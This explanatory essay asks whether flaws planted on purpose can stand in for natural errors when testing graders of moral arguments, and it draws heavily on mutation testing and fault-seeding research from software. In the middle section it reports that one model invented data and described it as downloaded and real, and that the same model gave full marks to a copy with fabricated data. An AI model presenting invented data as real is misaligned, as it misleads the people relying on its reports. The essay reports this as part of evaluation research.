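# Whether artificially seeded flaws can stand in for natural reasoning errors when testing graders of moral arguments

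## Planted and natural flaws in graded moral arguments

A grader of moral arguments is a person or a language model that reads an argument about what someone ought to do and reports its flaws or scores its quality. Ethics tutors have long done this with student essays. Researchers now need many more arguments graded, because people ask language models such as ChatGPT and Claude for moral advice. Humans can read only a small fraction of the replies, so other language models do much of the grading. Before anyone trusts a grader, human or machine, they need a way to find out how many flaws it misses.

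One way to test a grader of moral arguments is to plant an error in a decent argument and check whether the grader finds it. A planted flaw (or seeded flaw) is an error that someone put into a text on purpose, so the researcher knows where it is and what kind it is. A natural flaw is an error that a person or a model made without being asked to. A problem with this method is that graders in actual use will encounter almost only natural flaws.

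### Verdicts and justifications

Suppose Mia, Jo and Karim share a flat and pay equal rent. Jo's employer has cut her hours, so she asks Mia if she can pay £150 less a month for the next three months, with Mia and Karim covering the difference equally. Mia can afford the extra £75 a month. She wants to be fair, by which she means applying one rule to everyone, and she asks a language model whether to agree.

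The reply will contain a verdict (agree or don't) and usually a justification, the reasons for it. The verdict is easier to grade, because the grader only has to check it against an answer key, such as a panel's majority opinion. Most research has focused on verdicts. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) describes the field as treating moral reasoning mainly as label prediction, and *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) objects that existing evaluations look primarily at whether models match human judgments. But a matching verdict is weak evidence of good reasoning. A model could tell Mia to agree because Jo is in need, or because Jo comes first in the alphabet, and a grader using the key would mark both replies correct. A case like Mia's may not even have a key, since thoughtful people will disagree about it.

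Grading the justification means assessing the reasons for a verdict and leaving the verdict itself open, so a utilitarian and a Kantian can both score well. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) gave nine models 200 dilemmas without a clearly preferred answer, challenged each model with critical questions about its own argument, and had two models score the defence. They used the philosopher Trudy Govier's criteria, which require that the premises be reasonable to believe, bear on the conclusion, and together give enough reason to accept it.

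*MOREBENCH* (2025), a benchmark by Chiu, Lee, Calcott and colleagues, uses checklists instead. Experts in moral philosophy wrote more than 23,000 criteria for 1,000 scenarios and gave each criterion a weight between −3 and +3. A model then decides, yes or no, whether a reply meets each one. In one scenario, the strongest climber on a Himalayan expedition shows signs of altitude sickness. A reply gains credit for considering that the others may be in danger too, and loses it for recommending that the team leave the sick climber behind with a colleague.

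### Why researchers plant flaws

Neither procedure shows how many flaws the grader missed, because that requires a complete list of the flaws in each argument, and nobody has such a list for moral arguments. The best evidence for this is in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, where Zhu and Lazar (2026) had eleven language models write their own checklists for the *MOREBENCH* dilemmas and compared these with the philosophers' lists. Across all eleven models on 100 dilemmas, they counted 2,542 instances of a philosopher's criterion missing from a model's list and 5,748 instances of a model's criterion missing from the philosophers' list. Of the latter, 2,559 concern practical wisdom or framing and may not be moral considerations at all, so one can discount a good part of the models' surplus. On consequences, harm and benefit, the gaps were about equal, with 917 instances only on the human side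 and 878 only on the models'. Since each list includes criteria that the other lacks, the two combined are probably incomplete too.

Other ways of checking a grader have the same problem. The two grading models that Henselmans and colleagues used agreed on whether a defence had failed in 89.6 per cent of 3,389 cases. Because only 18.2 per cent of the scored defences failed, two graders who each failed that share at random would agree about 70 per cent of the time. Human reviewers then settled only the 352 disagreements, so they never saw flaws that both models missed.

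De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues compared their grader with crowd ratings on 15,000 pairs of arguments. When the smaller of their two models chose the same argument in both orders, it matched the crowd's preference 78.5 per cent of the time. That makes it a fair measure of what people like in an argument. But people can like an argument for how it sounds, and the researchers warn that training a model to produce highly rated arguments may select for arguments that sound good.

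Planting flaws gives the researcher a list of the flaws in a text, or at least of the planted ones. It also helps when a particular kind of natural error is scarce. In *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, almost none of the labelled answers contained a conceptual error but still reached the correct result, so the researchers planted one defect in each of 120 clean responses.

Planting flaws to test reviewers is older than language models. *Keep calm and carry on*, an essay on scholarly publishing, describes a study in which researchers added nine major and five minor errors to three accepted papers and sent them to reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. On average, the reviewers spotted between 2.6 and 3.0 of the nine major errors. Software engineers similarly make small faulty changes to a program to see whether its tests detect them, a practice called mutation testing.

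### The same advice with two different flaws

Here is a reply to Mia with a planted fallacy:

> I think you should agree. Jo did not choose to lose her hours, three months is a short time, and you can afford the extra £75. You also want to be fair, with one rule for everyone. Being fair means giving more to whoever needs more, so your own principle commits you to helping her. Karim would be paying £75 more as well, so I'd ask him before saying yes and look for another way if he can't manage it.

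The reply equivocates on "fair." Mia meant that the same rule binds all three flatmates, but the reply uses the word to mean help according to need, then holds Mia to a principle she never stated. The flaw is confined to two sentences, and without them the reply would be reasonable advice.

Now the same advice with a flaw of the sort that models produce on their own:

> You should agree. Jo did not choose to lose her hours, three months is a short time, and you can afford the extra £75. Friends who share a flat should be able to rely on each other when work goes wrong, and Jo would surely do the same for you. It would help to tell her soon, so she can stop worrying, and to put the end date in writing.

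The reply leaves out Karim, who would also pay £75 more a month and whom nobody has asked. Because the flaw is an omission, the grader can find it only by checking the reply against the people in the dilemma. Both replies are invented, so this omission only imitates a natural flaw, but real cases look much like it. *MOREBENCH* records one in which Gemini 2.5 Flash weighed the use of AI in mental health assistance and left out the patients. Other natural flaws lie in the link between reasons and verdict. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) reports that in some models the stated justification does not fit the action the model chose.

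A grader's detection rate is the share of a given set of flaws that it correctly identifies. If a researcher plants an equivocation in each of 40 replies and the grader points out 30 of them, its detection rate on planted equivocations is 75 per cent. To calculate the rate for a natural flaw, such as failing to consider a flatmate, someone first has to find every instance of that flaw in the replies.

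A false alarm is a flaw that the grader reports but that is not there. Unless researchers count false alarms, a grader could reach a perfect detection rate by objecting to everything. False alarms are hard to count when the researcher's list of flaws is incomplete. Suppose a grader objects to the line "Jo would surely do the same for you" in the reply that forgets Karim. Under the *MOREBENCH* instructions for experts, a good response makes no unwarranted assumptions about other people's motivations, so the objection has some merit. A researcher who had listed only the omission of Karim would still count it as a false alarm. Planting flaws does not solve this problem, because it gives the researcher a full list of the planted flaws but not of any flaws already in the text.

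*EngTrace* offers a partial remedy. It shows each grading model the altered step and, separately, the original step, and counts the defect as caught only if the model flags the altered version and not the original. In Mia's case, the grader would read the equivocating reply once with the two sentences about fairness and once without them. It would get no credit if it flagged muddled reasoning both times.

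Identifying a flaw is also different from giving a lower mark. One grader might give the equivocating reply nine out of ten but note that the meaning of "fair" has changed. Another might give it six because the tone is bossy. The second grader gave the lower mark but missed the equivocation.

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 computer science papers and counted an error as detected only if the review got both its place and its nature right. Two older open models found 12.1 per cent of the errors, and 22.2 per cent when prompted to cross-check the paper's claims. Newer models may well do better. On unaltered papers, the two models' average scores stayed between 7.0 and 8.1 out of ten for every group, from clear rejections to clear acceptances, while human averages ranged from 3.4 to 6.8. Scores that vary so little could hardly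 reflect a planted error, even if the review identified the error.

For 30 of the *MOREBENCH* cases, experts followed instructions to write poor arguments that missed the perspectives of many affected parties and connected the reasons only minimally to the conclusion. The checklists separated these from better arguments, but each text had so many faults that a low mark doesn't show which ones the grader noticed.

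### Seven faults in a data science project

*Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026) includes a small experiment with planted flaws. The study had seven language models write data science projects and grade them. Each project downloads a dataset, analyses it and presents the results in a short paper, and the grader marks the project against a rubric of 26 items worth 108 points. Alexander took one finished project that ran properly and scored well, made seven copies, and put a single fault into each. All seven models then graded every copy, and the unchanged original, three times. The 168 gradings cost about eleven dollars, and this low cost partly explains why researchers like to plant flaws.

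These are the average marks, in per cent, from four of the graders and from all seven together:

| Copy of the project | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | Haiku 4.5 | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 82 | 92 | 95 | 100 | 95 |
| Invented data, described as downloaded | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 14 |
| Adjustment for latitude missing from the analysis | 77 | 77 | 84 | 100 | 90 |
| Wrong main result in the headline | 82 | 87 | 89 | 100 | 92 |
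| Tests that check nothing | 80 | 88 | 92 | 100 | 92 |
| Wrong source named for the data | 83 | 90 | 91 | 100 | 93 |
| Causal claim from an analysis that shows only association | 85 | 86 | 91 | 100 | 93 |
| Broken reference to a table | 84 | 93 | 94 | 100 | 95 |

Only the invented data moved the overall mark substantially. Under the rubric, a project with generated data receives zero overall. Six graders gave zero and Haiku 4.5 gave full marks, so the average was 14 per cent. The same rule requires the grader to quote the offending passage, so here, unusually, the grader who lowers the mark also identifies the flaw.

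The average mark fell by five points when the paper left out the latitude adjustment but still claimed to have made it, mostly because of two graders, GPT-6 Sol (92 to 77) and GPT-6 Luna (95 to 84). The other five faults left the average between 92 and 95. When the same model grades the same project three times, its marks differ by almost 4 points on average, so drops of that size mean little. Opus 5.5 gave three of the faulty copies slightly higher marks than the original. GPT-6 Sol's repeat marks differ by only about 2 points, so the 5 points it took off for the wrong headline and the 6 for the causal claim were probably responses to those faults.

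The graders may have noticed the other flaws even though the marks don't show it. The rubric item for cross-references is worth one point out of 108, so a grader that spotted the broken reference and deducted the full point would lower the mark by less than one per cent, which is well within the noise. Alexander tabulates only the marks, not the written comments, so a grader that wrote "the headline is wrong" and took off two points looks the same as one that noticed nothing and marked slightly more strictly. Getting a detection rate from this experiment would require reading the comments.

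One of the seven planted faults, invented data presented as real, also occurred naturally in the same study. Haiku 4.5 often generated data for its own projects and described them as real, and 15 of its 21 first submissions received zero for it. When every model graded those 21 submissions, Haiku 4.5's marks averaged 54 per cent, but Opus 5.5's averaged only 2 per cent and GPT-6 Sol's averaged zero. Haiku 4.5 had also given full marks to the planted version, while GPT-6 Sol and Opus 5.5 had penalised it. For this fault, the planted version would have been a decent guide to which graders to trust.

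Invented data may be an easy case, since it is one definite act that a strict rule forbids regardless of who commits it or why. Equivocating on "fair" and forgetting Karim have much less in common. A grader could be excellent at spotting words that change their meaning, yet never check whether an argument leaves out a flatmate. It is therefore an open question whether catching a large share of the flaws that researchers plant in moral arguments predicts how well a grader will catch the flaws that language models produce unprompted.

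## What it means for planted flaws to stand in for natural ones

Suppose a grader catches 82 per cent of the flaws that a researcher planted in a set of moral arguments. The researcher could hope to learn any of three things about natural flaws:

- Equal rates: the grader catches about 82 per cent of the natural flaws too.
- Same ranking: if this grader beats another on planted flaws, it also beats it on natural ones.
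- Coupling: a grader that catches the planted flaws will also catch the natural ones.

Which of these matters depends on the purpose of the test. A company that wants to know how many bad replies its grader misses needs equal rates, or at least a known ratio between the two. If it only wants to choose between two graders, the ranking is enough. Coupling would suit someone who wants a pass mark, accepting only the graders that find every planted flaw and trusting them with everything else.

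### Ranking and coupling without equal rates

Planted flaws can rank graders in the same order as natural flaws even when the catch rates differ greatly. If three graders catch 90, 70 and 50 per cent of planted flaws and 45, 35 and 25 per cent of natural ones, each planted rate is twice the natural rate, but the order is the same. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (Eigler, Libovický and Hurych, 2026) measures this kind of agreement for automatic metrics that score generated text. It ranks the metrics once on texts that a language model damaged on purpose and once against human judgments, then correlates the two rankings. This correlation, which the paper calls the meta-correlation, varied widely from task to task.

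The term "coupling" comes from mutation testing, where a mutant is a copy of a program with a small planted fault. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, say a complex fault is coupled to a set of simpler ones when any test that catches all the simpler faults also catches the complex one. They treat this as separate from the question of whether detecting more mutants goes along with detecting more real faults.

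Coupling doesn't require equal detection rates. Suppose 20 graders read the two flawed replies to Mia. Four catch the planted equivocation on "fair," and those four are among the sixteen that notice the other reply leaves out Karim. Every grader that caught the planted flaw also caught the natural one, so the coupling is perfect, even though 20 per cent caught the planted flaw and 80 per cent caught the natural one. If instead ten graders catch only the equivocation and the other ten catch only the omission, the rates are equal, at 50 per cent, but there is no coupling.

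*An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) measures the two separately. Its "coupling strength" is the share of inputs exposing a mutant that also expose the real fault. Its other measure is symmetric: the number of detections the mutant and the real fault share, divided by the total number of detections of either. In the example with the four and the sixteen graders, the first measure would be 4 out of 4 and the second 4 out of 16.

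Coupling concerns a test that catches all the planted faults, so it gives no assurance about a grader that catches 82 per cent of them. The textbook chapter *Fault-Based Testing* (2007) makes a similar point about programs. It says a partial score is meaningful only if the planted faults occur about as often as the corresponding actual faults. The chapter calls that assumption implausible and therefore advises testers to aim for 100 per cent, which they can reach by adding tests until every mutant fails. The limitation matters a lot for graders because someone assessing a grader usually has to take it as it is, even when its score is partial.

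### The inference, premise by premise

People most want to infer equal rates, for example, that a grader that caught 82 per cent of the planted flaws also catches about 82 per cent of the natural ones. This inference is valid if all of the following are true.

1. The planted flaws really are flaws. If a researcher's edit leaves the argument sound, a grader that says nothing has made no mistake. Even a few bad items can shift a score. In a worked example in *Fault-Based Testing*, a set of tests catches one of four mutants, or 25 per cent, but one of the four turns out to behave exactly like the original program, so the proper score is 33 per cent.

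2. Planting a flaw leaves the other flaws in the text as they were. Suppose a reply to Mia has forgotten Karim, and a researcher plants a bad inference in it: "Karim earns more than Jo, so he must want to help." The new sentence is a flaw, but it also brings Karim into the discussion and partly repairs the omission. This happens in software too. In *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique*, researchers took 17 Pascal programs that different people had written for the same task and made 408 faulty versions, each with one planted error. Now and then the planted error corrected an error that was already there.

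3. The grader reads the test texts in the same way as it reads everything else. Alharbi's two models found nearly twice as many planted errors when the prompt told them to cross-check the paper's claims. A detection rate from a prompt like that applies only to graders that get the same prompt in actual use.

4. The types of flaw are equally common in both sets. If fallacies make up most of the planted flaws, they also make up most of the natural ones.

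5. Within each type, the planted flaws are as easy to find as the natural ones.

A researcher can check much of this without seeing a natural flaw, for instance by asking a second philosopher to confirm that each planted flaw is a flaw and by keeping the prompt constant. But checking the proportions and the difficulty requires knowing what the natural flaws are like.

The Pascal experiment offers some evidence on difficulty. Measured by how long a program ran before it failed, both the planted errors and the programs' own errors could be arbitrarily hard to locate, and the researchers took this to support the assumption that the two are about equally difficult. I would not lean on that: *two sets of errors can both run from easy to hard and still have very different averages.*

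The experiment also showed that some errors were harder to find than others of the same type, so a handful of planted omissions may not represent even planted omissions in general.

### Splitting the gap in two

When the planted and natural detection rates differ, some arithmetic shows how much of the gap comes from the mix of types and how much from differences within a type. For each type of flaw, let p be its share of the natural flaws and q its share of the planted ones. Let n be the grader's detection rate on natural flaws of that type, and s its rate on planted (seeded) ones. The overall natural rate N is the sum of p × n over all types, and the overall planted rate S is the sum of q × s. Then

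N − S = Σ(p − q)s + Σp(n − s)

The sum containing (p − q) is the effect of the mix of types, and the sum containing (n − s) is the effect of differences within types.

Suppose a researcher plants flaws that are 80 per cent fallacies and 20 per cent omissions. Grader A catches 90 per cent of the planted fallacies and 50 per cent of the planted omissions, so S = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. Natural flaws are 30 per cent fallacies and 70 per cent omissions, and the grader catches 70 per cent of these fallacies and 30 per cent of these omissions, so N = 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. The grader misses 58 per cent of natural flaws even though it caught 82 per cent of the planted ones.

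The gap of 0.40 has two equal parts. If the planted flaws had come in the natural proportions, the grader would have scored 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62. The fall from 0.82 to 0.62 is due to the mix, because omissions are harder for this grader and more common among natural flaws. The remaining fall, from 0.62 to 0.42, is because natural flaws are harder to find than planted flaws of the same type.

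Planted and natural flaws of the same type could still differ. A researcher who plants an omission might delete the sentence about Karim but leave in "tell them both soon," which reveals that someone is missing, while a model that never considered Karim would leave no such clue.

The two effects can also cancel out. If Grader A had caught 0.96 of the natural fallacies and 0.76 of the natural omissions, N would have been 0.82, equal to S, even though the mix was wrong and the planted flaws were too hard. A match between the overall rates in one study is therefore weak evidence that they will match in the next, where the mix may differ.

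Demographers have used this kind of arithmetic for decades. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) recounts that the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published it in 1955 to compare rates such as the death rates of two populations. One population may have a higher death rate because its people are older, or because people of any given age are more likely to die. Kitagawa weighted each part by the average of the two populations, whereas the formula above uses planted rates for one part and natural shares for the other. This choice can slightly change the sizes of the two parts, but for Grader A both versions give 0.20 and 0.20.

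### A reversed ranking

Now add Grader B, which is worse at fallacies but better at omissions. All figures are percentages of flaws caught:

| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Planted fallacies | 90 | 75 |
| Planted omissions | 50 | 70 |
| All planted flaws (80% fallacies, 20% omissions) | 82 | 74 |
| Natural fallacies | 70 | 50 |
| Natural omissions | 30 | 50 |
| All natural flaws (30% fallacies, 70% omissions) | 42 | 50 |

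Anyone choosing by the planted flaws would pick Grader A, and would end up with the grader that misses more natural flaws.

Reversals like this have happened with software tools. Pearson, Campos and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating & improving fault localization techniques*, studied techniques that rank the statements in a faulty program by how suspicious they are, to help programmers find the fault. Earlier research had compared such techniques mostly on artificial faults. Pearson and colleagues repeated ten of the published comparisons. Seven held up on 3,242 artificial faults, but none held up on 323 real faults, where four were reversed and six showed no significant difference. For example, a technique called Metallaxis beats one called Ochiai on artificial faults but loses to it on real ones. Only three of the ten differences were more than negligible even on artificial faults, so a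 wide lead on planted flaws would presumably be harder to overturn.

### What reweighting can repair

If the mix is wrong, a researcher can reweight the results by averaging the planted detection rates in the natural proportions. This gives the 62 per cent calculated above for Grader A, and 0.3 × 75 + 0.7 × 70, or about 72 per cent, for Grader B. The reweighted rates correctly rank Grader B above Grader A.

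But both reweighted figures are still at least 20 points too high, because reweighting doesn't correct for differences between planted and natural flaws of the same type. These differences can also make the reweighted ranking wrong. Suppose Grader B had caught only 30 per cent of the natural omissions, the same as Grader A. It would then have caught 36 per cent of all natural flaws, below Grader A's 42. The original planted scores would have ranked the two graders correctly, and reweighting would have reversed that ranking.

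Reweighting also requires knowing the natural proportions, so people have to find and classify a sample of natural flaws. If they overlook omissions more often than fallacies, the sample will contain too few omissions, and the reweighted score will still give fallacies too much weight.

If nobody planted a type of flaw, the researcher has no detection rate to reweight for it. Suppose that a fifth of natural flaws are verdicts that don't follow from the stated reasons, and that the rest are fallacies and omissions in the same 30 to 70 ratio as before. Even if the researcher knew how often Grader A catches natural fallacies and omissions, its overall detection rate could be from 34 per cent, if it never catches a mismatched verdict, to 54 per cent, if it always does. Planting more fallacies would not narrow that range.

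*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) divides a drop in a model's performance into several terms, one of which covers unfamiliar cases. In one example, a model trained on data from West Virginia to predict whether people have jobs was right 70 per cent of the time there and 61 per cent of the time in Maryland. If Maryland has more people from groups that the model already found difficult, reweighting the West Virginia data may help. If people of the same description are more or less likely to have a job in Maryland, or if Maryland has groups that are rare in West Virginia, someone may have to collect new data in Maryland. For a grader of moral arguments, the new data would be natural flaws that people have identified, or planted flaws of the missing type.

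In software, planted bugs often leave out types of bug that occur naturally. A mutant, which is a copy of a program with a planted bug, typically changes a single statement, but Pearson and colleagues report that 76 per cent of real bug fixes span several statements.

### Estimating how many flaws remain

If equal rates held, researchers could use planted flaws both to score a grader and to estimate how many natural flaws nobody has found, a number they lack for moral arguments. Harlan Mills of IBM suggested this method for computer programs in the early 1970s. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report for the US Air Force, traces it to biologists who count fish and other animals by marking some of them.

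Suppose a programmer plants 20 bugs in a program, and a tester who doesn't know where they are finds 15 of them, along with 30 real bugs. The tester found three quarters of the planted bugs. If the same is true of the real ones, there were 30 ÷ 0.75 = 40 real bugs, and 10 remain. But if real bugs are half as likely to be found, the tester found only 37.5 per cent of them, so there were 80, and 50 remain. The counts are the same in both cases, so the tester cannot tell from them which estimate is right.

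*Fault-Based Testing* compares the mistake to counting trout by tagging chub. Researchers can reasonably estimate the number of chub in a lake by tagging 1,000 of them and seeing how many of the chub that fishermen catch have tags. The same tags can be used to estimate the number of trout only if trout are as easy to catch as chub.

In an invented example from the Air Force report, a program has 1,900 bugs of its own, of which 60 per cent are easy to find, 30 per cent medium and 10 per cent hard. A programmer plants 100 more in the same proportions. The tester finds 551 of the program's own bugs and 29 of the planted ones, none of them hard. Dividing 551 by 0.29, the share of planted bugs found, still gives the correct total of 1,900. If all 100 planted bugs had been easy, the tester would have found about 40 of them, and the estimate would have been roughly 1,380. The method works here because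 the planted bugs match the real ones in their mix of categories and in their difficulty within each category. The programmer would have to know that mix in advance to plant them this way.

The report also describes a version that needs no planted bugs. Two testers search the same program separately. If one finds 20 bugs, the other finds 25, and 5 are on both lists, then the first tester found a fifth of the second tester's bugs and so perhaps a fifth of all bugs, which would make 100 in total. Two graders could do the same with moral arguments, and every flaw they found would be natural. But if some flaws are hard for everyone to find, both graders will find mostly the easy ones, their lists will overlap too much, and the estimate will be too low. The estimate will also leave out any kind of flaw that neither grader thinks to check for, such as forgetting Karim, the third flatmate.

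## The coupling effect in software testing

A program has far too many possible bugs for testers to plant them all, so testers who use mutation plant only small ones. For the rest, they rely on the coupling effect, the hypothesis that tests which catch simple faults also catch most complex ones. *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing* (Jia and Harman, 2011) traces the method to a paper that Richard Lipton wrote as a student in 1971.

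### Four mutants of a late-fee calculator

Suppose a library charges £2 for each day that a book is late, up to a maximum of £30. A programmer writes a function that takes the number of days and returns the fee in pounds:

```
def late_fee(days):
    fee = 2 * days
    if fee > 30:
        fee = 30
    return fee
```

The programmer has two tests. A book that is 2 days late should cost £4, and a book that is 40 days late should cost £30. The function passes both.

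To find out how good these tests are, a tester makes mutants of the function, each with one small change. The changes follow rules called mutation operators, such as "replace one arithmetic sign with another". Software can apply these rules to produce mutants in bulk. In *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?*, Gay and Salahirad applied 31 operators to only the lines that programmers had changed to fix 144 bugs, and got 32,002 mutants.

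The tester then runs both tests on every mutant. A test kills a mutant if the mutant's result differs from the original's. Here are four mutants of the late-fee function and the fees they return:

| Change | 2 days late (should be £4) | 40 days late (should be £30) | Killed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `2 * days` becomes `2 + days` | 4 | 30 | No |
| `fee > 30` becomes `fee < 30` | 30 | 80 | Yes |
| `fee = 30` becomes `fee = 0` | 4 | 0 | Yes |
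| `fee > 30` becomes `fee >= 30` | 4 | 30 | No |

The tests killed two of the four mutants. The mutant with the plus sign survived the first test because 2 + 2 equals 2 × 2, and the second because the function cuts both £42 and £80 to £30. The tests are therefore too weak, since they would also miss the error if a programmer typed a plus sign by mistake. A third test, which checks that the charge for a book 5 days late is £10, kills this mutant because it returns £7.

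Inspecting surviving mutants can also reveal a bug in the original program. The textbook chapter *Fault-Based Testing* describes mutants of a program that converts line endings between operating systems. One author used the program regularly and believed it to be correct. The authors expected a file with mixed line endings to kill one mutant, but the mutant survived because the original program mishandled the file in the same way.

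### Mutants that no test can kill

The other survivor, `fee >= 30`, could behave differently from the original only when the fee is exactly £30, and then it sets the fee to £30, which changes nothing, so no test can kill it. Testers call this an equivalent mutant and leave it out of the score. The first two tests therefore scored two out of three, and the third test raises the score to three out of three.

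Equivalent mutants can be hard to recognise. The line-ending program stops with an error when its position in a block of memory is at or past a limit. One mutant stops only when the position is exactly at the limit. This change is harmless, though it looks dangerous, because the position rises by one at a time and can't skip the limit. A tester has to understand the rest of the program to see this.

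No algorithm can identify every equivalent mutant, because whether two programs always behave alike is undecidable in general. People therefore have to judge many of the surviving mutants themselves. If they dismiss a killable mutant as equivalent, the mutation score comes out too high.

### Why small changes might be enough

The case for planting only small faults goes back to *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978). Jia and Harman identify two hypotheses in the paper. The first, the competent programmer hypothesis, is that programmers write programs that are close to correct, so a few small changes would fix them. The second is the coupling effect.

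*Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, 1980) explains how the two are connected. Suppose the programmer had really written `2 + days`. The correct program is one small change away, so it is a mutant of the faulty one. To kill that mutant, the tester needs an input where adding and multiplying give different results, such as 5 days. On that input the faulty program returns £7, and anyone who knows the fee should be £10 will notice the bug.

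The same reasoning works in general. Suppose a program passes a set of tests, and those tests kill every nearby program that behaves differently from it. If a nearby program is correct, it also passes the tests, so it must behave exactly like the program under test, which is therefore correct too.

There are too many nearby programs to test them all. A thousand single changes can make 499,500 pairs, and far more groups of three. If the coupling effect holds, the tester can skip these combinations and kill only the mutants with one change.

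Budd and colleagues proved that the coupling effect holds for decision tables, a very simple kind of program. Each rule in a table lists "yes", "no" or "don't care" for several conditions, followed by the actions to take. Each mutant changes one "don't care" to a "yes" or "no". If each rule leads to a different set of actions, and a few other assumptions hold, tests that distinguish the original table from all these mutants also distinguish it from any table that has the same conditions and actions but behaves differently. A table with 20 conditions and 10 rules has at most 400 such mutants, but more than a million possible inputs.

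But the result may not hold if two rules can share the same actions. The paper gives two tables, each with four conditions, that treat one input differently. The tables agree on eight tests that are enough to kill every mutant of the first table.

No such proof exists for ordinary programs, and *Hints on Test Data Selection* presents the coupling effect as an empirical principle that there is no hope of proving. Its evidence was that tests written for single-change mutants also killed every one of more than 22,000 selected mutants with several changes.

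Researchers also read too much into the competent programmer hypothesis. They often cite it to show that mutants resemble programmers' mistakes, as *Mutation testing its days in the limelight are over* (2021) points out, but a program can be a few changes away from correct even though no mutation operator would make those changes. Gay and Salahirad accept that mutants look little like real faults, and base the case for using mutants on how mutants and faults behave when the tests run. If they are right, that case depends mostly on the coupling effect.

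### Complex mutants and complex faults

In 1992 the software researcher Jeff Offutt distinguished two versions of the coupling effect. In the general version, tests that detect all the simple faults in a program will detect a high percentage of the complex ones. In the narrower version, the mutation coupling effect, tests that kill all the mutants with one change will kill a large percentage of those with more than one.

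The difference between complex mutants and real complex faults matters because researchers can make complex mutants by combining simple ones, then count how many the tests kill. Offutt did this for three programs and found that tests written to kill single-change mutants killed over 99 per cent of the mutants with two or three changes. But researchers cannot make real complex faults this way, and a real fault may not be a combination of the changes that mutation operators make. Offutt's result therefore leaves open whether complex faults are easier to detect than complex mutants, a question Liu mentions in notes on Offutt's paper, *Investigations of the Software Testing Coupling Effect*.

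The 99 per cent is also an average over combinations that are mostly easy to kill, since each contains two or three changes that a test could detect. *A Model to Estimate First-Order Mutation Coverage from Higher-Order Mutation Coverage* (2016) cites evidence that uncoupled mutants become rarer as researchers combine more changes. *Efficiently Finding Higher-Order Mutants* (2020) is about the exceptions, combinations whose parts interact in ways that make the whole hard to kill. Offutt's result is compatible with a small number of these, which could matter most to a tester.

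### Two faults that cancel out

Tests that catch two faults separately can miss them together if one fault hides the other. Testers call this fault masking. Suppose the programmer of the late-fee function makes two mistakes, charging £3 a day instead of £2 and counting one day too few:

```
fee = 3 * (days - 1)
```

These are the fees, in pounds, after the function has applied the £30 limit:

| Days late | Correct fee | £3 a day | One day too few | Both mistakes |
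|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 10 | 15 | 8 | 12 |
| 40 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

A test with a book 3 days late catches either mistake alone but misses the two together. Tests with books 2 or 5 days late still catch the combination. The combined bug escapes only if the mistakes mask each other on every test that would otherwise reveal it.

### The theory of composite faults

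In *The Theory of Composite Faults*, Gopinath, Jensen and Groce (2017) try to calculate how often masking should happen. They replace the coupling effect with the hypothesis that if an individual test detects a fault in isolation, it will, with high probability, still detect that fault when others are present. Unlike the original coupling effect, this hypothesis also applies to tests with a partial score.

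Their model is a two-step program in which the output of the first step is the input of the second. In the late-fee function, the first step counts the days and the second turns the count into a fee. If the first step is faulty and turns 3 days into 2, a test detects the fault because the fee is £4 instead of £6. If the second step is faulty too, the first fault stays hidden only if the second step happens to turn 2 days into exactly £6.

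Suppose every possible second step is equally likely to follow the fault. With m possible inputs and n possible outputs, there are nᵐ different functions, because each input can have any of the n outputs. Masking fixes the output for one input, which leaves nᵐ⁻¹ functions. The chance of masking is therefore nᵐ⁻¹ / nᵐ, or 1/n, and the test still detects the fault with probability 1 − 1/n.

If the fee can be any whole number of pounds from 0 to 30, then n is 31, and the test still detects the first fault about 97 per cent of the time. If the second step can only output yes or no, n is 2, and a random second fault hides the first fault half the time. So the theory gives real assurance about a single test only when there are many possible outputs.

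The calculation assumes that the numbers of inputs and outputs are finite, that every input has an output, and that the faulty versions take and return the same types of value as the correct ones. It also assumes that the program can be divided into two steps with one fault in each.

The least realistic assumption is that all wrong functions are equally likely. Gopinath and colleagues note that a small bug in a sorting program will probably produce a bad sort and is very unlikely to produce a random shuffle. They argue that this should make masking rarer still. Given 2 days, a slightly faulty second step will usually return £4 or something near it, which the test has already shown to be wrong. That is plausible, but charging £3 a day is also a small slip, and it hides the other mistake when the book is 3 days late. The researchers say that they cannot assign probabilities here and that the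 question needs evidence.

Gopinath and colleagues also disagree with an earlier theorist, K. S. H. T. Wah, in whose model the coupling effect weakens as a program gains steps. They merge each correct step with a faulty neighbour and find that the average rate of masking stays at 1/n, because each further faulty step gives the right value one time in n, whatever input it receives.

Their evidence came from 25 Java projects in the Apache Commons collection. They undid past changes to the code one at a time and kept the reversals that made at least one test fail. They then joined these into 1,126 random pairs. They estimated that 99.9 per cent of the tests that detected the separate faults also detected the pair. In one large project they combined up to 64 reversals at once, and the figure was still 99.0 per cent.

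These averages hide some masking. In the beanutils project, an average of 4.8 tests detected the separate faults, but only 1.6 detected the pair. This barely affects the overall figure because the researchers estimated it by fitting a straight line through zero, which gives most weight to faults that many tests detect. They noted that the loss was concentrated among faults that few tests detect. Those are also the faults most likely to escape a weaker set of tests.

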